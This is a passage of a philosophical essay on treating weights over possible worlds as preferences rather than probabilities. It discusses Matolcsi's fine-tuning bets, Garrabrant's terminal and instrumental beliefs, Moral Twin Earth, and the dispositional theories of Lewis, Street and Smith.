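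The result also depends heavily on the step from 10% to 1%, which cuts the odds from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. He gives no calculation for this step. With his numbers, someone can start with very unworldly values and still live an ordinary life, but other numbers that look just as reasonable would give the mystical worlds a larger part in that life.

### Betting on a fine-tuned universe

Some physicists think that life is possible only if certain constants of nature lie in a narrow range. Matolcsi uses this idea to test OSAC. In the example, theories A and B seem equally good, and both predict a million equally real worlds, one for each value of a constant from 1 to 1,000,000. Theory A predicts that all of these worlds can support life, while B predicts that only one can, without specifying which. We measure the constant in our world and get 343,551. If we weigh the theories by how many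 inhabited worlds they predict, B's weight falls from 50% to about one in a million. Matolcsi finds this too harsh, because even very good evidence for B could then fail to persuade us.

His own calculation uses six distributions. If the broadest has a weight of *p*, the others are as follows:

| | All worlds | Only worlds with life |
|---|---|---|
| Both theories together | *p* | 0.5*p* |
| Theory A alone | 0.1*p* | 0.05*p* |
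| Theory B alone | 0.1*p* | 0.05*p* |

People like us can affect half of the broadest distribution, all of A's, and almost none of B's, since nearly all of B's worlds are empty. They can also affect everything in the right-hand column, which brings the total to 0.5*p* + 0.1*p* + 0.6*p* = 1.2*p*. Only the last 0.05*p* depends noticeably on B, because almost all the inhabited worlds in the combined distribution are A's. Matolcsi should therefore bet on B as if its probability were 0.05 ÷ 1.2, or 4.2%.

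He gets a higher figure if he also assumes, as he thinks is quite likely, that nobody can affect more than a negligible part of all the worlds, inhabited or not. The left-hand column then drops out, leaving 0.6*p*, and B gets 0.05 ÷ 0.6 = 8.3%. He thinks this is about right for a theory that requires our world to be one of the lucky few.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 8.3% depends on giving each theory's own distribution a weight of 0.1*p*. Matolcsi's general rule requires only that these two weights total less than the combined distribution's weight. If each were 0.01*p*, B would get about 1%. If each were 0.3*p*, it would get almost 19%, and the rule allows anything up to 25%. He also says that two theories shouldn't get their own distributions if they differ only in how a coin landed, which would put B back at about one in a million. He can use the calculation to work out what he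 has to care about to bet at 8.3%, but he has to decide separately whether he cares about that.

Matolcsi's result depends less on his exact weights when B predicts in advance that the one habitable world has the constant 343,551. Each theory now has exactly one inhabited world that matches what we see, so counting such worlds leaves B at 50%, even though it predicted the exact constant. Under OSAC, the people who see 343,551 control everything in B's inhabited distribution and about a millionth of each of the others. He would be more than 99.99% confident in B, and almost any similar weights would give nearly the same answer.

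### Ruling out obelisks by decree

Matolcsi briefly discusses the civilisations that build golden obelisks or print out worlds to give them more weight. He doesn't care more about people with a bigger monument, and is confident that his final weights will include a "no shenanigans" clause. He sees no obligation to make his moral theories mathematically elegant.

Rejecting a formula for the weights because it gives monstrous results would be cheating if the weights measured how real things are, because disliking the consequences of a fact doesn't change it. If the weights are values, Matolcsi is entitled to reject the formula, as moral philosophers often do. But he worries that he can make up weights for each puzzle until he gets the answer he wanted, and calls this flexibility partly a virtue and partly a danger.

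We can test whether a decree is more than an excuse by checking whether the reason for it applies to another case. Around 2008, technical faults twice delayed the start of the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator. Some people wondered whether the machine would destroy the world if it worked, so that survivors could exist only in branches where it had failed. This idea resembles the theory that specified the constant in advance, and the same method could make the faults count as strong evidence of danger.

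Matolcsi rejects that conclusion. If colliders were deadly, most surviving people would be in branches where nobody had built one. The faults would alarm only someone who gave a lot of weight to the average life in worlds where people built a deadly collider. He finds that an unnatural group to care about, and he avoids giving much weight to groups defined by human activity because doing so invites obelisk races. He can use this reason in other cases, but he applies it loosely, since he also gives some weight to worlds where humanity never leaves Earth. He would still give the unnatural group a little weight, and if the collider kept failing until the chance of that many failures was about one in a billion, his concern for that group would outweigh everything else he could affect, and he would want the machine destroyed.

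OSAC has also led him to a conclusion he didn't want. Someone who cares only about reducing suffering might hope for life here to die out, but should want us to spread to the stars if part of their care goes to the average life across all inhabited branches, provided we expect to cause less suffering than the average civilisation does. Suppose a million beings are suffering in another branch, and we fill our own, equally weighted branch with a million contented beings. Average suffering then falls by half, though every victim suffers exactly as before.

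Matolcsi calls this the weirdest result of OSAC and the one he is least comfortable with, and he accepts that a reasonable person could refuse to give any weight to that average. He tentatively keeps it, partly because he also needs the weight he gives to inhabited worlds in order to believe theory B after its successful prediction.

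## If the weights are preferences, can anyone be wrong about them?

Garrabrant conceded that nothing objective separates his weights from those of someone who cares mainly about worlds with a teapot in orbit. That seems to make it too hard for anyone's weights to be wrong. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi imagines a friend who puts the chance that Bigfoot is in the next room at 50%. If weights are like tastes in ice cream, Matolcsi has no grounds to object, yet he feels sure that the 50% is wrong in some important sense. A creationist and an atheist would also differ only in taste, with the creationist caring more about worlds that God made six thousand years ago and the atheist caring more about worlds where life evolved.

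A simplicity prior isn't enough to dismiss the claim that Bigfoot is in the next room. Matolcsi points out that some convoluted universal computer has "Bigfoot next door at this moment" built into its programming language, so a very short program produces it. The empty rooms he has seen before fit that program as well as the ordinary one, so they aren't evidence against it. Opening the door would settle the question, but he has to decide whether to risk being eaten before he knows the answer. If the room turned out to be empty, his friend could then claim that Bigfoot was in the room after it.

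### Basic and derived weights

Garrabrant gives a partial answer in *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, where he divides beliefs the way we divide values. We want a terminal value for itself, and an instrumental value because we think it will help us get something else. Similarly, a belief is terminal if the agent simply gives more weight to the worlds where it is true, and instrumental if the agent holds it because some other belief seems to imply it. An instrumental belief can be mistaken, because the implication may not hold.

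Garrabrant's example is a coin that he knows has a 90% chance of landing heads. He therefore cares nine times as much about the worlds where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails, so he would rather receive a dollar if it lands heads. You don't know that the coin is biased, so you give heads 50%. You based that figure on Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, which leads you to expect this coin to behave like the coins you have seen before. Garrabrant says your 50% is wrong because you overlooked that he chose the coin for a thought experiment.

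This explains the mistake of someone who misses a clue. Without a clue, 50% would have followed correctly from your basic weights and what you had seen, and you would merely have lacked information. Garrabrant could still say that you would come to agree with him if you watched the coin for a while. Suppose you start by thinking a coin like his is a hundred times less likely than a fair one. If you then see 18 heads in 20 tosses, you should think it about 16 times more likely than a fair one.

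If Matolcsi's friend expects rooms he hasn't opened to resemble the ones he has opened, his 50% doesn't follow from his own assumptions, and he is wrong whether weights are beliefs or preferences. The same goes for a creationist who trusts radioactive dating but rejects, without a reason, any age over six thousand years. But if she gives most of her weight to worlds that God made recently, with the fossils already in the ground, fossils can't show that she is wrong.

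People can also still be wrong about mathematics. One participant in the discussion asked whether worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 should matter about as much as those where it is 7. Another replied that uncertainty about mathematics still gets ordinary probabilities, and that only uncertainty about where one is becomes a question of values. They added that anyone who came to believe in logically inconsistent worlds would have to treat uncertainty about mathematics as a question of values too.

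An agent with settled preferences can't choose its probabilities freely either. Many pairs of probability and utility fit the same choices, but changing only one of the two changes the choices. Suppose Anna still values every house equally but lowers the probability of the northern flood from 0.9 to 0.5. The northern wall now scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the southern wall 0.5 × 50 = 25, so she builds in the south, although her real preferences favor the north. For the same reason, people who care about the worlds where they lose a lottery can't make buying a ticket sensible by choosing to give more weight to the worlds where they win. But hardly anyone has settled preferences about whole worlds, and someone with only a vague idea of how to act still has to work out how much each world should count.

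Nor does any of this help with the basic weights. If your belief in Occam's razor is terminal, Garrabrant says, it can't be wrong.

### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers have a similar problem with moral words, and they approach it through Hilary Putnam's example about water. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. An Earthling who says "Water is H₂O" and a Twin Earthling who says "Water is XYZ" don't disagree, because each is right about the liquid their own word refers to.

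Richard Boyd and some other moral realists think that "good" works in much the same way. On Boyd's view, it refers to whatever natural property regulates how people use the word, even if they understand that property poorly. In 1991, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged this view with a thought experiment about Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants are very like us and also use "good" and "right" to guide their actions. But the property that regulates our use of these words fits a moral theory about consequences, while the one that regulates theirs fits a theory about duties. Suppose an Earthling says that it is right to break a promise to help two strangers, and a Moral Twin Earthling says that it is wrong. On Boyd's view, both can be correct, because they are talking about different properties.

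Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, repeat the argument with humans and Martians who learn each other's languages and do business together. Surely, they say, each side would translate the other's moral words into its own and then argue about morals. They call a theory "chauvinistic" if it ties the meaning of a word so closely to one group's standards that real disagreements disappear. They think the same problem arises between humans, and quote Putnam on his dispute with a colleague, Robert Nozick, about whether governments may spend money on welfare. More reflection seems unlikely to lead the two men to agree, but they are obviously not just using words differently.

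We can set up the same case with Clara and Dora, who have almost the same mind, but Clara measures simplicity with Computer A and Dora with Computer B. World 1 therefore has 1,024 times the weight of World 2 for Clara, and the reverse is true for Dora. Both know that the two worlds exist and what happens in them. They can help either 100 people in World 1 or 200 people in World 2.

| | Help 100 people in World 1 | Help 200 people in World 2 |
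|---|---|---|
| Clara's score | 102,400 | 200 |
| Dora's score | 100 | 204,800 |

Clara says "World 1 matters more", and Dora says "World 2 matters more". If "matters" works as Boyd thinks "good" does, each is correctly describing her own weights and they have nothing to argue about. But they want different people helped, and they would argue if they had to agree on where to send the aid.

According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, many philosophers think the objection is fatal to any version of realism it applies to. Others advise realists to accept that the two communities don't really disagree, a response that *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) examines. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the example stops being convincing once we fill in the details. It also suggests how people could conflict without contradicting each other. Their moral judgements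 might state facts, while the last "ought" before they act expresses a decision. Clara and Dora could then clash over what to do even if all their beliefs were true, so their arguing doesn't show that either has the wrong weights.

Horgan and Timmons stand by the intuition that the communities disagree, and their paper *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* defends it again, this time against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to explain it away. But the intuition is less reliable about worlds. People have argued about promises and welfare for centuries, whereas hardly anyone has argued about whether to measure simplicity with Computer A or Computer B, and many would accept that the choice is a matter of taste.

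### Correct weights, or correct for whom?

A moral realist thinks there are moral facts and that they are largely independent of anyone's attitudes. A realist about weights will say there is a correct ratio between World 1 and World 2, and that at least one of the two women has it wrong.

This realist has to explain how the word "matters" refers to the correct weights. If its meaning comes from the theory that Clara's community would reach after ideal reflection, then Dora's community, which would reach a different theory, means something else by the word. If its meaning comes only from truisms that both communities accept, such as "a world that matters more should count for more when we choose", then it doesn't single out one set of weights, because every set satisfies those truisms. Horgan and Timmons present moral realists with the same choice and expect them to fail whichever option they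 take. They would rather develop a theory of moral language that doesn't posit moral facts.

A relativist says that Clara and Dora are both right, each by her own standard. Horgan and Timmons illustrate this kind of view with two people talking about "the national president". One says the president is a crook and the other denies it, and both may be right because they come from different countries. If "matters" likewise means "matters by my weights", that explains why neither Clara nor Dora has got a fact wrong. A relativist can still criticise weights that someone has derived badly. But if the creationist's weights really are basic, the relativist can tell her only that they are wrong by an atheist's standard, which she already knew.

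### Lewis's theory of value

Relativists and realists of this kind disagree about whether anything could show a person's basic weights to be mistaken. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, from a 1989 symposium) presents a theory on which something could, even though values depend on our attitudes. Lewis holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. According to Nolan, Lewis thinks that valuing a thing means desiring to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when we are fully acquainted with the thing in imagination. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would stop doesn't value smoking in this sense. Lewis calls his theory subjective, but he denies that whatever we think about values is automatically true.

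If program length sets Garrabrant's weights, a world where everyone hears a voice from the sky hardly counts. Suppose he imagines the lives of the people in that world in as much detail as he can, and finds that he doesn't want to care so little about them. By Lewis's theory, he was wrong about how much that world matters, even though he hadn't misread any evidence or made a logical error. This test is less helpful for stranger worlds, because nobody can vividly imagine life under laws that take millions of bits to write down. The test may therefore bias us towards worlds like ours just because we can picture them.

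A defender of the theory also needs to say who "we" are. Nolan explains that this depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions, and that in the extreme case "we" may include only the speaker. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the lack of convergence as a recurring problem for such theories. If Clara and Dora would still differ after imagining both worlds perfectly, then on Lewis's theory each has her own values, which is very close to relativism. Freiman, in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, therefore includes dispositional theories among those that the thought experiment threatens.

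We also have to choose whose attitudes to use when judging a world whose inhabitants would value cruelty even under ideal conditions. Cruelty is good there if we use the inhabitants' attitudes, but bad if we use our actual attitudes, because we are disposed to value kindness in every world. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that other things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but adds that "it comes too close for comfort". Garrabrant judges by our actual attitudes, both about killing and about simple worlds.

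Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, from the same symposium, argues that this doesn't make our attitudes any less arbitrary. I may dislike the version of me who cares nothing for justice, but that version dislikes me for not caring only about myself, and each attitude looks peculiar beside the other. The problem is worse if all possible worlds are real, because then Clara and Dora both exist, and each will call her own attitudes the actual ones.

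### Coherent eccentrics

The philosopher Sharon Street defends people whose values are bizarre but consistent, whom she calls "ideally coherent eccentrics". Her best-known example comes from Parfit, who imagined a hedonist with "future Tuesday indifference". This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day, even though he will mind the agony as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes.

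Parfit's case is supposed to show that some preferences are irrational in themselves. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* agrees, arguing that a fully rational hedonist would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Street's "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) argues that what matters to someone depends on the attitudes they start with, so reason alone can't rule out any of those attitudes. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) disagrees with her, but reports her observation that if the hedonist's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. We can use this conflict to explain what is odd about him without saying that reason forbids his indifference.

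An agent can care about worlds in equally eccentric ways. A participant in the discussion of *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* considered a man who cares only about worlds where God will speak to him from the heavens at 14:15 tomorrow, and who can therefore treat that event as certain. The participant found it unsatisfying to allow such weights but had no compelling argument against them. Another reader asked what the man would want at 14:16 if he had heard nothing. The reply was that an agent who finds himself in an unimportant world should improve the most important world he can still change.

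That answer works only if the silent worlds have some weight. Suppose they have one millionth of the total, and that giving away his savings tonight is worth 1 if God speaks and −1,000 if God doesn't. The gift's weighted value is then about 0.999999 − 0.001 = 0.999, so he gives the money away. If he updates at 14:16, he then cares only about the silent worlds, and he may resent his earlier self for caring so little about what would happen to him. He is then in much the same position as Parfit's hedonist on a Tuesday morning. If he is updateless, he doesn't resent his earlier self and would give the money away again, and there is nothing wrong with him by Street's standard.

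Critics find Street's view harder to accept when the eccentric is dangerous. If an ideally coherent Caligula wants above all to torture people, the view seems to imply that he has good reason to do it. According to a commenter on a post by exapologist (2013), part of Street's reply is that we have to set aside certain linguistic intuitions. Anyone who does so should also find Moral Twin Earth less convincing, since it depends on intuitions about when people mean the same thing.

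### Preferences that reason requires

Street, Lewis and the relativists all make values depend on attitudes that could have been different. But one can hold that weights are part of an agent's preferences and still think that some preferences are correct. Smith takes this position about morality. He starts from the difference between disliking people and disapproving of them. A citizen of Leningrad may dislike Berliners, but it would be absurd to think that Berliners are mistaken in not wanting to live in Leningrad. But when we disapprove of people who care nothing for justice, we do think they are mistaken. Smith concludes that this disapproval makes sense only if reason requires concern for justice.

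Smith compares moral concern with wanting the means to one's ends. Someone who thinks an end is worth pursuing and knows how to achieve it, but has no desire to take the necessary steps, violates a norm of reason. Smith suggests that this principle may be valid in the same way: if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, at least when nothing counts against it. On his account, an act is right if you would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of this kind. Rightness then depends on what people would want, but all rational creatures would want the same thing.

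Smith's principle refers to pain and the power to relieve it, not to God's voice or the length of a program. If it is valid, it counts against anyone who gives no weight to people they could help. But it doesn't specify how desirable the help is, so Clara and Dora can't use it to decide which world to favour. We can't solve this by counting everyone's pain equally, because equal weights on infinitely many worlds lead back to infinite totals.

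Smith quotes Lewis's objection to this approach, which is that it won't help to "juggle terms" by calling the disposition to value the right things part of rationality. The philosopher Simon Blackburn likewise dismissed the hope of proving nasty people unreasonable as "the holy grail of moral philosophy". Smith replies that arithmetic also rests on dispositions we have to take for granted, such as our readiness to answer "12" when asked for the sum of 7 and 5, and that this doesn't make arithmetic arbitrary. The comparison is less convincing for weights on worlds, because almost everyone answers 12, but there is no such agreement about universal computers. Smith admits that there may be no valid moral principles of the kind he describes. In that case, he says, every claim that an act is right would strictly be false, unless we changed what we mean by "right".

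Believers in correct preferences and believers in reality fluid both think that some weights are correct, but only the first group can count a strong and considered moral reaction, such as the one against golden obelisks, as evidence about which ones. This evidence is most useful against extreme weights, such as giving almost no weight to billions of people because they heard a voice. It is much less useful for choosing between Clara and Dora, because most people have no moral reaction to a choice of programming language.
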